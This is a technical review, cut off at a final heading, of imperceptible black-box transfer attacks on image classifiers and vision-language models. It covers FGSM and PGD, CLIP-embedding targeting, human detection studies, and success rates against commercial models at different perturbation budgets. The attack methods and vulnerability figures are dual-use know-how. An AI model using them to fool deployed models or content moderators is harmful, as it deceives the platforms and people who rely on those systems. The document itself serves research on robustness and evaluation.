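# Imperceptible black-box adversarial attacks: why small perturbations rarely transfer between models

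## What is a transfer attack, and what is its perturbation budget?

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker adds to a model's input to make the model err. In a digital image, the attacker adjusts pixel values. The adjustments can be too slight for a person to notice and still make an image classifier (a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) switch to a wrong label. Researchers have studied this effect since 2013, first in classifiers and later in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences. Their interest is partly practical. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a spammer who perturbs an image file so that a social network's spam detector misses it.

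How an attacker finds the perturbation depends on what they know about the victim, the model they want to fool. With white-box access, they have the victim's weights, the numbers set by training, and can calculate how its output responds to each pixel. With black-box access, they don't have the weights and can't do this calculation, which leaves two options. In a query attack, they send the victim altered images and use its outputs to adjust the perturbation. In a transfer attack, they compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose weights they do have, and use it unchanged against the victim, hoping it fools the victim too.

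Papers define "black-box" differently. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2024) calls query attacks grey-box and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can observe only the victim's outputs. Kurakin and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover both query and transfer attacks.

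An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer chosen in advance. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the victim makes the required kind of error. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. In Kurakin and colleagues' 2017 contest, the best untargeted entry succeeded against the competing defences 78% of the time, and the best targeted entry succeeded 40% of the time.

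### The attack as a constrained problem

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. A classifier comes with a loss J, a number that is small when the output fits the label and large when it does not. The attacker wants it large. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, state the task as a maximisation under a limit, which for a surrogate f_s reads:

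$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker can change every value in the image by up to ε, the perturbation budget. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the chosen wrong label.

The victim model appears nowhere in this formula. The attacker maximises one function, and success depends on another.

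In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a given label. Most transfer research instead fixes the budget first and then counts successes, which makes attacks much easier to compare.

### One step and many steps, on three pixels

The standard tool is the gradient, a list with one number per pixel value that gives how steeply the loss rises as that value goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest use of it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction:

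$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big)$$

For example, suppose an image has three grey pixels with values 120, 64 and 200, and a toy surrogate has the loss 0.5·p₁ − 0.1·p₂ − 0.1·(p₃ − 203)². The gradient at the starting point is (0.5, −0.1, 0.6), so the signs are plus, minus, plus. With ε = 8, FGSM changes the pixels to 128, 56 and 208. The second pixel moves as far as the others, although its gradient is the smallest in magnitude, because the L∞ budget lets each pixel change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change.

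The loss rises by 3.2. It would have risen further if the third pixel had stopped at 203, where its contribution is greatest, but the step moved it to 208. FGSM overshot because it uses a linear approximation of the loss, and this loss curves over a step of eight levels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a value strays outside the budget, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection". The update, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives it, is

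$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(x^{t}))\big)$$

where Π is the projection. With α = 2 and ε = 8 the three pixels go as follows.

| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Rise in the surrogate's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 64 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 | 122 | 62 | 202 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 124 | 60 | 204 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 126 | 58 | 202 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 128 | 56 | 204 | 5.6 |
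| 5 | 130, back to 128 | 54, back to 56 | 202 | 5.6 |

The third pixel now hovers around its best value, and the loss rises by 5.6 with the same budget. In practice, PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Kurakin and colleagues point out that this random start is the only difference between PGD and the older iterated FGSM, which is why they find the name confusing.

Suppose the victim has the same loss except for one coefficient, which is −0.2 on the first pixel where the surrogate has 0.5. The PGD perturbation changes the victim's loss by −1.6 on the first pixel, +0.8 on the second and +0.8 on the third. These changes sum to zero, so the attacker has used the whole budget without raising the victim's loss. Real networks are far more complicated, but transfer fails on them for the same reason: the perturbation that raises the surrogate's loss raises the victim's loss too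 little or not at all.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small steps can do damage. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, a sign step changes its output by ε·m·n. The effect grows with the number of inputs while the budget per pixel stays fixed, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. Zhang and colleagues report that later work disputes this as a full explanation, especially for large perturbations, though the method built on it remains in use.

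### Why ε comes in steps of 1/255

A digital image usually stores each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels from 0 to 255. Software often rescales these to run from 0 to 1, which makes one level 1/255, so papers write the same budget as either 16/255 or 16. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than one level, because an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range. Their best-known picture, a panda that the GoogLeNet classifier mislabels after one FGSM step, uses an ε equal to the smallest bit of the 8-bit encoding. Finer perturbations may be lost when the image is saved, and Kurakin and colleagues note that rounding to 8 bits can sometimes defeat an attack that searches for the smallest possible change.

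On the 0 to 255 scale, a mid-grey value of 128 can end up anywhere from 124 to 132 at ε = 4, from 120 to 136 at ε = 8, and from 112 to 144 at ε = 16. These changes are about 1.6%, 3.1% and 6.3% of the full range. Each of a colour pixel's red, green and blue values can change by the full ε. Two neighbouring pixels that began with the same colour can move in opposite directions, so at ε = 16 they can end up 32 levels apart. Sign-based methods do push most values to the limit or near it, which leaves a faint texture over the whole picture. ε limits the strength of this texture but doesn't determine its pattern.

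### How 16/255 became the usual budget

A budget of 16 most likely became standard because of a competition on adversarial attacks and defences that Google Brain organised in 2017 at NIPS, the machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attack programs and defended classifiers, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The attackers could not probe the defences, so they in effect had to use transfer attacks. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew the budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a later account of the rules, states that the limit was meant to keep the distortions visually imperceptible. Whether a budget of 16 does so has to be tested on viewers.

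The organisers had a precedent for this value. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and co-workers had earlier tried FGSM on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, with ε from 2 to 32. The winning attack and defence teams both used the contest's upper limit, ε = 16. Dong and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, used it in the main experiments of their paper. The team behind the winning defence, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), trained it on 14 kinds of attack, all at that limit.

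Nine years later Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them at 16/255, "following common practice". Their untargeted tests use ten iterations with a step of 1.6/255, the same settings Dong and colleagues used, and Dong's method is the default base for several of the families of attack they compare. Their test set of 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images matches the contest's development set in size and description. The obvious reading is that researchers copied the budget from the contest, since the step size, the iteration count and apparently the images came along with it, though this isn't proof. Using the same budget keeps results comparable across papers, but it also means that the headline figures in the literature were measured at the largest budget the contest allowed.

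### When the victim is a vision-language model

A vision-language model writes an answer instead of choosing from a list of labels, so the attack needs another objective. The model's vision encoder is a network that typically cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model produces its answer from them and the user's question. A perturbation can therefore affect the answer only by changing the vectors.

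Many encoders can also summarise a whole image in a single vector, its embedding. In CLIP, a widely used open encoder, training on captioned images has placed pictures with similar content close together. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a target image x_t, say a photograph of a bus, and perturbing the original picture x until the surrogate encoder E_s gives it nearly the embedding of the bus:

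$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos\big(E_s(x+\delta),\,E_s(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As before, the attacker computes a gradient, steps by its sign and projects back into the budget. The attacker needs no labels, and the surrogate needs no language model. If the victim's own encoder also places the altered picture near the bus, the language model will tend to describe a bus. An untargeted attack instead pushes the embedding away from that of the original picture. Because the victim answers in free text, researchers also have to decide what counts as a success, which is already clear with a classifier.

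### The first observations of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer in the same paper that introduced adversarial examples. With full access they could be remarkably sparing. For AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, they made a random selection of photographs come out as "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, less than two levels out of 255. (Their measure is a root mean square over all pixels, so single pixels could move further than that.)

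They then tested whether such perturbations were specific to one network. They split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves that shared no images, trained small networks on each, and tried perturbations made for one network on the others. At a distortion of about 0.06, perturbations that always fooled the network they were made for fooled one trained on the other half only 5 to 8% of the time. Random noise of the same strength caused errors in 2 to 3% of cases, so the effect was real but small. Even in this first experiment, larger perturbations transferred more often. Scaling the same perturbations up to 0.1 raised the rate to between 22 and 50%, while errors from noise stayed under 3%.

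Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the observation to attack a model they could not inspect. They had the online service MetaMind train a digit classifier, then trained a surrogate on the labels it gave to 150 digits. They generated new images in the directions where the surrogate's output changed fastest, had the MetaMind model label them, and trained the surrogate again, for six rounds. FGSM perturbations from the surrogate fooled the MetaMind model 84% of the time. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, classified 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, and its perturbations still fooled the MetaMind model 79% of the time.

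The attack was a hybrid, since it used queries to build the surrogate and relied on transfer only in the last step. Its budget was 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 76 levels. The perturbation was considered acceptable if people could still recognise the digit. That test is reasonable for images made almost entirely of black and white, but it is much weaker than requiring that nobody notice the change.

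A black-box, imperceptible attack must combine a high success rate with a small ε and no access to the victim. Each of the early experiments met two of these three requirements. Szegedy and colleagues reliably made a network misclassify images as ostriches with tiny changes, but they needed the network's weights. When they tested their digit perturbations at the original size on a second network, without using its weights, most failed. Papernot and colleagues reached a high success rate without the victim's weights, but they used thousands of queries and a budget nearly five times the later convention.

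## How small must a perturbation be before people stop noticing it?

Experimental psychologists call the smallest change a person can detect the just noticeable difference, and *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) adapts the idea to adversarial images. No perturbation budget ε separates changes that nobody sees from changes that everybody sees. People catch a faint change on some trials and miss it on others, so any threshold has to be defined by a detection rate. Visibility also depends on factors other than ε.

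### Why the same ε can look different

An L∞ budget doesn't restrict how many pixel values reach the limit or what pattern they form. With ε = 8, an attacker could brighten a whole photograph by 8 levels, which would look like a slightly longer exposure. They could instead raise and lower alternate pixels by 8, which gives a fine grain, or raise and lower alternate blocks several pixels wide, which gives a coarse mottle. All three perturbations have the same ε and the same average size, but they look different.

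The grain and the mottle differ in spatial frequency, the number of light-dark alternations in a given width. Human vision is most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and cannot detect very fine patterns. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) suggests that people may miss pixel-level perturbations because of limits on acuity, resolution and contrast sensitivity, which have little to do with how they recognise objects. If so, visibility also depends on the screen and the viewing distance, and zooming in reveals some of the missed detail. The picture's texture matters too, because fur or gravel hides grain that would show against a clear sky.

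Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, blame much of the visible damage on saturation, which occurs when many pixel values change by exactly +ε or −ε, the maximum allowed. This produces coloured speckle and ringing along edges. When they penalised saturation in Dong and colleagues' momentum attack, a learned measure of visual difference fell by 31%, although the largest change was still 16. They think the measure fell because fewer values reached the limit.

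### What image metrics miss

Researchers who want more than ε usually turn to image metrics. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared change to the pixel values (MSE) in decibels, with higher figures for smaller changes:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

PSNR ignores pattern entirely. The uniform brightening, the grain and the mottle described above would all score 30.1 dB.

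LPIPS compares the features that a trained image network computes from the original and altered images, and a lower score means a closer match. It does respond to pattern, but it averages over the whole image, so one conspicuous flaw in an otherwise clean picture may barely change the score. Both metrics also need the original, which a viewer seldom has.

A no-reference measure such as NIQE scores only the altered picture, based on how far its statistics depart from those of undistorted photographs. The score doesn't show whether the grain came from an attacker or from a cheap camera.

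These metrics can give opposite rankings of how clean two attacks are. Dai and colleagues compared PGD with OPS, a far stronger transfer attack, at ε = 16. PGD did much better on LPIPS (0.155 against 0.293 for OPS) but worse on NIQE (8.29 against 6.75), where lower scores are better on both. Dai and colleagues concede that no such metric matches human perception and call studies with human subjects the natural next step.

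### The visibility of 23 transfer attacks

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) scored 23 transfer attacks on five image metrics, with plain PGD as the baseline. All the attacks had the same budget, ε = 16, and all 23 did worse than PGD on both PSNR and LPIPS. The table shows a selection of the attacks and the share of attacked images that a transformer-based classifier misclassified.

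| Attack | Transformer's errors, ε = 16 | PSNR, ε = 16 | LPIPS, ε = 16 | LPIPS, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (baseline) | 21.2% | 28.1 | 0.175 | 0.058 |
| DI (random resizing and padding) | 36.9% | 28.0 | 0.176 | 0.062 |
| MI (momentum) | 31.4% | 24.9 | 0.290 | 0.104 |
| BIA (trained generator) | 50.3% | 24.6 | 0.400 | 0.161 |
| CDA (trained generator) | 82.1% | 24.2 | 0.337 | 0.103 |

The PSNR column shows that these attacks change the image by different amounts under the same limit on ε. If every pixel value moved by the full 16 levels, PSNR would be 24.05 dB, and CDA comes close to that. PGD's 28.1 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 10 levels. (The 24.05 dB and 10-level figures are calculated from the PSNR formula.) In the last column, BIA at ε = 8 has nearly the same LPIPS as PGD at ε = 16, so an attack with half the limit can alter the picture almost as much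 by this measure.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that stealth may conflict with transferability, but their figures support this only loosely. CDA and BIA, which train a network to generate perturbations, transfer well and score badly on stealth. But DI fools the transformer much more often than PGD does while barely worsening PSNR or LPIPS, and the momentum method improves less on PGD's success rate and looks considerably worse. Dai and colleagues also object to comparing attacks at a fixed ε, since a stronger attack could match PGD's success rate at a smaller ε.

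Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also checked the metrics against human opinion. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples compared 3,000 pairs of attacked images, either choosing the one with higher visual quality or rating the two as similar. Like the metrics, the students ranked the generated perturbations last. Because no pair included a clean image, the study ranks the attacks but doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed them.

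### Can people pick out the attacked images?

A detection test has to mix clean images with attacked ones and count the errors on both. Zhao, Li and colleagues ran such a test on M-Attack-V2, their transfer attack on vision-language models, in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026). Participants saw 25 attacked and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each "perturbed" or "clean". At ε = 16, they labelled 42% of the attacked images as perturbed and 98% of the clean ones as clean. At ε = 8, the figures were 27.4% and 93.1%. According to the paper, the ε = 16 result means that 58% of attacked images pass human inspection even when people know to look for perturbations.

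Participants judged 58% of the attacked images to be unperturbed, but the perturbation wasn't invisible. They flagged the other 42%, compared with only 2% of the clean images. If they had seen no difference and guessed at random, they would have flagged both kinds at about the same rate.

Signal detection theory, the standard treatment of such tests in psychology, separates what people can see from how readily they say so. It assumes that every image leaves the viewer with some impression of oddness, that this impression varies from image to image along a bell curve, and that the viewer says "perturbed" whenever it passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the curve for clean images and the curve for attacked ones, in standard deviations:

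$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell the two kinds of image apart. Zhao, Li and colleagues don't report d′, so the last three rows below are calculated from their pooled rates.

| | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images labelled perturbed (hits) | 42% | 27.4% |
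| Clean images labelled perturbed (false alarms) | 2% | 6.9% |
| z of the hit rate | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| z of the false-alarm rate | −2.05 | −1.48 |
| d′ | 1.85 | 0.88 |

Many of the misses occurred because participants said "perturbed" only when fairly sure. With the same eyesight and a cut-off halfway between the two curves, they would have labelled about 82% of all images correctly at ε = 16 and 67% at ε = 8, compared with 50% for guessing. So the perturbation is quite visible at ε = 16 and faint but still visible at ε = 8.

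These estimates are rough. Two per cent of 25 clean images is half an image, so a few answers either way can change them a lot. At ε = 16, shifting the clean-image score by its reported spread of 1.6 points gives a d′ between 1.6 and 2.5. At ε = 8, shifting it by the reported 2.3 points gives 0.7 to 1.1. It is somewhat reassuring that the two ranges don't overlap, but this is one small study of one attack.

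It may also have been a favourable attack to test. In a second task, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks on vision-language models, all at ε = 16. The experimenters told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. All 40 were perturbed, so the rates at which participants picked each attack's images had to average 50%, and they measure only how noticeable each attack was relative to the others.

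| Attack | Share picked as perturbed | Mean change per pixel value, in levels (converted) |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 13.8 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.3 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 9.9 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 7.9 |

Participants picked AnyAttack's images far more often than SSA-CWA's, although SSA-CWA changed the pixels more on average. A perturbation's pattern seems to matter as well as its size. The 42% detection rate at ε = 16 is for one of the two less conspicuous of the four attacks, so people would probably have detected AnyAttack more often.

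### Smaller budgets, shorter looks and side-by-side viewing

Zhao, Li and colleagues did not test ε = 4. Since d′ roughly halved when the budget did, linear extrapolation would put it near 0.4 at ε = 4, or about 59% correct at best. But two points are weak evidence for a linear trend, and sensitivity to very faint patterns may well drop faster.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) surveyed people on perturbations of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations and noticed larger ones at a "semi-consistent rate". The paper's introduction gives that rate for "ε = 4.8", which was not tested and is most likely a slip for 4 and 8. If so, some viewers can sometimes see perturbations at ε = 4, which fits the rough extrapolation.

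Viewing conditions can change these figures considerably. The most tightly controlled experiment is in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which computed perturbations to disturb neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, then tested whether people could see them. Fifty people recruited online saw two images for a tenth of a second each, separated by an equally short grey gap, and said whether they were identical. Half of the test pairs were identical, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the smallest perturbation, people were right 51% of the time. The same people scored 97.4% on occasional pairs of plainly different pictures, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

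This is good evidence of invisibility, but only for a very small change seen very briefly. The budget was an L2 norm of 1, the square root of the summed squared changes on the 0 to 1 scale. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each value by about two thirds of one level. By the same arithmetic, a perturbation with every value at the ε = 4 limit is about six times as strong. A tenth of a second is also too short to search a picture for speckle.

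*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) describes a test that is harder for the attacker. Participants saw either two copies of the original image or the original beside an attacked copy, and clicked "Identical" or "Different". Viewers who have the original can compare the two images directly, so they don't need to know what an unaltered photograph should look like. The paper adds that visible artefacts depend on the attacked model, the data, the attack method and how confident the attacker wants the model to be in its wrong answer, so a threshold found for one attack may not hold for another.

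### Whom the perturbation has to deceive

The easiest person to deceive is a casual viewer who scrolls past the picture with no reason to suspect it. Even participants who had been warned missed more than half of M-Attack-V2's images at ε = 16, and unsuspecting viewers would presumably miss more. The spammer in Kurakin and colleagues' example may only need to fool casual viewers.

An automatic detector reads exact pixel values, so the limits of human eyesight don't apply to it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify which of their 24 attacks, PGD included, had produced a given image. It was right 60% of the time, against 4% for guessing, and it recognised the generated perturbations without error, which shows that the attacks leave recognisable traces. All the images in that test had been attacked at ε = 16, so the result doesn't show how often a detector would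 wrongly flag ordinary photographs.

The warned inspector falls between the two. An example is a content moderator who knows that some images are altered and can look for as long as they like, but doesn't have the originals. From here on, "imperceptible" means that such a person can't tell attacked images from clean ones better than by guessing, so d′ is at or very near zero. An automatic detector may still be able to tell them apart.

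By this standard, perturbations at ε = 16 are perceptible, and so are those at ε = 8 for the one attack with usable figures. Perturbations at ε = 1 or 2 are probably imperceptible. The evidence at ε = 4 is too thin to settle the question, but it leans slightly towards visible. Transfer studies rarely test whether people notice the perturbations, but nearly all of them state ε, so this report has to use ε ≤ 4 as a somewhat generous working threshold for imperceptibility.

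## How much does transfer success fall as the budget shrinks?

Isolating the effect of the budget requires running one attack on the same images and the same victims at several values of ε. Two papers from one group do this for commercial vision-language models. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called M-Attack on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested its successor, M-Attack-V2, on five newer models. Both attacks work on random crops of the image and use several CLIP encoders as surrogates. Both are also targeted. For each of 100 pairs of photographs, the attacker perturbs the first so that the victim will describe the second.

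| Victim model | Attack | Success, ε = 4 | Success, ε = 8 | Success, ε = 16 | ε needed for 50% (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 26% | 82% | 95% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | M-Attack | 11% | 46% | 78% | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 | M-Attack | 1% | 5% | 29% | above 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 13% | 44% | 68% | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 51% | 64% | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | M-Attack-V2 | 19% | 49% | 58% | 9 |
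| Gemini 3.8 Flash | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 69% | 94% | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | M-Attack-V2 | 57% | 98% | 100% | below 4 |

(The last column comes from drawing straight lines between the measured points, so it is rough.)

Transfer success falls on every victim model as the budget shrinks. At ε = 4, the working threshold for imperceptibility, the attack fails on at least 80% of images for six of the eight models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that every transfer attack they tested stays weak at this budget on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two hardest victims in their main comparison. Neither paper tests ε = 1 or 2, where the perturbation would be more likely to go unnoticed.

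Grok 4.7 is the exception, with more than half the attacks on it succeeding at ε = 4, although the attacker has no more access to it than to the other models. So changing each pixel value by at most four levels is enough, in principle, to make a commercial model describe content from one photograph when it is shown another. The small size of the perturbation therefore can't be the only thing protecting GPT-6 Astra at that budget.

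Transfer success falls most steeply at different budgets for different victim models. On GPT-4o, halving the budget from ε = 16 to ε = 8 lowers the success rate by 13 percentage points, and halving it again lowers the rate by another 56. On Claude 3.5, the first halving lowers the rate by 24 points and the second by only 4, because the rate is already close to zero at ε = 8. Testing GPT-4o only at ε = 8 and ε = 16 could easily give the impression that the budget hardly matters. A high success rate at ε = 16 is also a poor predictor of success at ε = 4. GPT-4o, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 all have rates of 94% or more at ε = 16, but their rates at ε = 4 are 26%, 20% and 57% respectively.

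The curve also depends on the attack. Zhao and colleagues ran the original M-Attack on the same five new victim models. At ε = 4, it succeeded on 4 to 8% of images for the three GPT-6 models, 9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24% for Grok 4.7. M-Attack-V2's success rate was at least twice as high on every model. Three other attacks, AttackVLM, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack, never exceeded 5% on any of the five.

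Zhao and colleagues attacked Claude Sonnet 5.5 only at ε = 16, so their results don't show how success against it changes with the budget. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 97% of the time at ε = 16. The very low success rates against Claude 3.5 may therefore not predict how newer Claude models will do.

### What counts as a success

In both papers, the victim model describes the perturbed image and the target image separately. A second language model, the judge, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as successful if the rating exceeds 0.3.

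This threshold is low, because Li and colleagues told the judge to give 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that are "related but not highly similar", meaning they share a general theme. If the target image showed a child eating cake, a description of a family dinner could plausibly pass. Descriptions of the same subject from a different perspective, or with details missing, should get 0.5 to 0.7.

Li and colleagues also counted successes at higher thresholds, using 1,000 images at ε = 16. When they raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4, M-Attack's success rate fell from 86.8% to 61.4% on GPT-4o, from 76.3% to 44.4% on Gemini 2.0 and from 19.4% to 5.5% on Claude 3.5. About a quarter of the GPT-4o images had therefore counted as successes only because of a shared theme. At a threshold of 0.7, which requires the same subject and core meaning, the rates were 39.9%, 28.4% and 3.1%.

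The second measure, keyword matching, depends less on a judge's sense of similarity. Li and colleagues labelled each target image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". A language model then checks which of these keywords, or words of similar meaning, appear in the victim model's description of the perturbed image. The papers report results at three levels of strictness, which require matching roughly one keyword, half of them or all of them. The results for GPT-6 Astra are as follows.

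| Measure | M-Attack-V2, ε = 4 | M-Attack-V2, ε = 8 | M-Attack-V2, ε = 16 | AttackVLM, ε = 4 | AttackVLM, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating above 0.3 | 13% | 44% | 68% | 2% | 2% |
| At least one keyword | 32% | 55% | 79% | 12% | 14% |
| At least half the keywords | 20% | 36% | 56% | 5% | 7% |
| All keywords | 4% | 13% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

AttackVLM almost never works, which makes it a useful baseline for accidental keyword matches. By the judge's rating, it succeeds on 2% of images, but the victim's description contains at least one keyword on 12% of images. For the other four victims, the share is 13 or 14%. Quadrupling the budget barely changes the share, so these matches are most likely accidental. Many photographs show someone eating or standing outdoors, and a keyword for one photograph will often fit another.

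M-Attack-V2's 32% success rate at ε = 4 is about 20 points above what an ineffective attack gets, and its 79% at ε = 16 is about 65 points above. Success drops sharply on every measure when the budget shrinks from 16 to 4. Measured by the margin over an ineffective attack, it falls to roughly a third of its value at ε = 16, and by the judge's rating or the strictest keyword measure, it falls to about a fifth.

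Comparisons between the two papers are less reliable than comparisons within either, because the papers used different judges. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o for keyword matching, while Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol for both measures, and it was also one of the models they attacked. A stricter or more generous judge could shift all the figures in one paper relative to the other. It would affect the shape of each curve less, since the same judge scored all three budgets within each paper.

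A targeted attack can fail and still keep the victim model from describing the picture correctly. Li and colleagues found that many descriptions from failed attacks by older methods called the picture "blurry" or "abstract". For failed AnyAttack images, 13% of answers were this vague on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 76% were on Gemini 2.0. An attacker who only wanted to spoil the answer would count some of these as successes. The sweeps don't measure this kind of success, so they probably understate how much a perturbation at ε = 4 disturbs the victim.

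### How firm the percentages are

Each figure in the first table is based on 100 image pairs. The 95% confidence interval is about 8 to 21% for 13 successes and 13 to 29% for 20. These intervals overlap, so the data aren't enough to rank GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash by how well they resist the attack at ε = 4. Grok 4.7's interval, 47 to 66%, is well above the others.

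These intervals account only for sampling error. Zhao and colleagues report M-Attack-V2's success at ε = 16 in several separate experiments, apparently with the same settings, which provides a second check.

| Victim model | Main comparison | Step-size experiment | Budget sweep | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 69% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 69% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 72% | 58% | 61% |
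| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The first three columns each use 100 pairs. Their figures differ slightly for the two models that are easy to attack and widely for the others, with 18 points between the highest and lowest for GPT-6 Luna. Some variation is expected because the attack picks its crops at random, and Zhao and colleagues queried the commercial models with default sampling, so the same picture can get a different description on another try. Providers also update their models, as the paper notes. But 18 points is more than chance would usually produce with samples of this size.

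The first table's figure of 58% for GPT-6 Luna at ε = 16 is therefore doubtful. If the true rate is closer to 76%, the drop to 19% at ε = 4 is steeper than the table shows.

The column for 1,000 images is the most trustworthy. Its 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra is 50 to 56%, which excludes the 68% from the budget sweep. The 1,000-image figure is also the lowest in the row for four of the five victims. The first M-Attack also had lower success on 1,000 images than on 100, falling from 95% to 86.8% on GPT-4o and from 29% to 19.4% on Claude 3.5. The usual 100 pairs may be slightly easier than average. If the results at ε = 4 are too high in the same proportion, GPT-6 Astra's 13% should be about 10%.

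The main finding holds despite these uncertainties. Even on the least favourable reading for GPT-6 Astra, cutting the budget from ε = 16 to ε = 4 lowers the success rate from 50% to 21%, a drop of more than half. The sweep also uses the same image pairs at every budget, so an unusually easy or hard set would tend to shift the whole curve up or down.

### A second attack at ε = 8

Claude 3.5's 5% at ε = 8 depends heavily on the attack. *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2025) reports success rates on image captioning of 84.8% against GPT-4o and 47.1% against Claude 3.5 at the same budget. The GPT-4o rate is close to M-Attack's 82%, but the Claude 3.5 rate is about nine times M-Attack's.

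Scoring could explain part of that difference, since changing the threshold alone cut M-Attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 by more than two thirds. But more lenient scoring would probably have raised the rate on GPT-4o too, and that rate did not rise. Hu and colleagues' attack, which changes the surrogates, the loss function and the data, therefore probably transfers better to Claude 3.5. If so, the low success rates for that model in the first table are partly due to a weakness of M-Attack.

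Transfer success also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues also tried to make the models misread text in images, and with twice the budget, ε = 16, they succeeded 31% of the time on GPT-4o and 24% on Claude 3.5. Captioning may be easier to attack because a caption only has to convey the gist of the target image. The sweeps for M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 both use captions, so their results may overstate success on tasks that depend on small details.

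### Image classifiers

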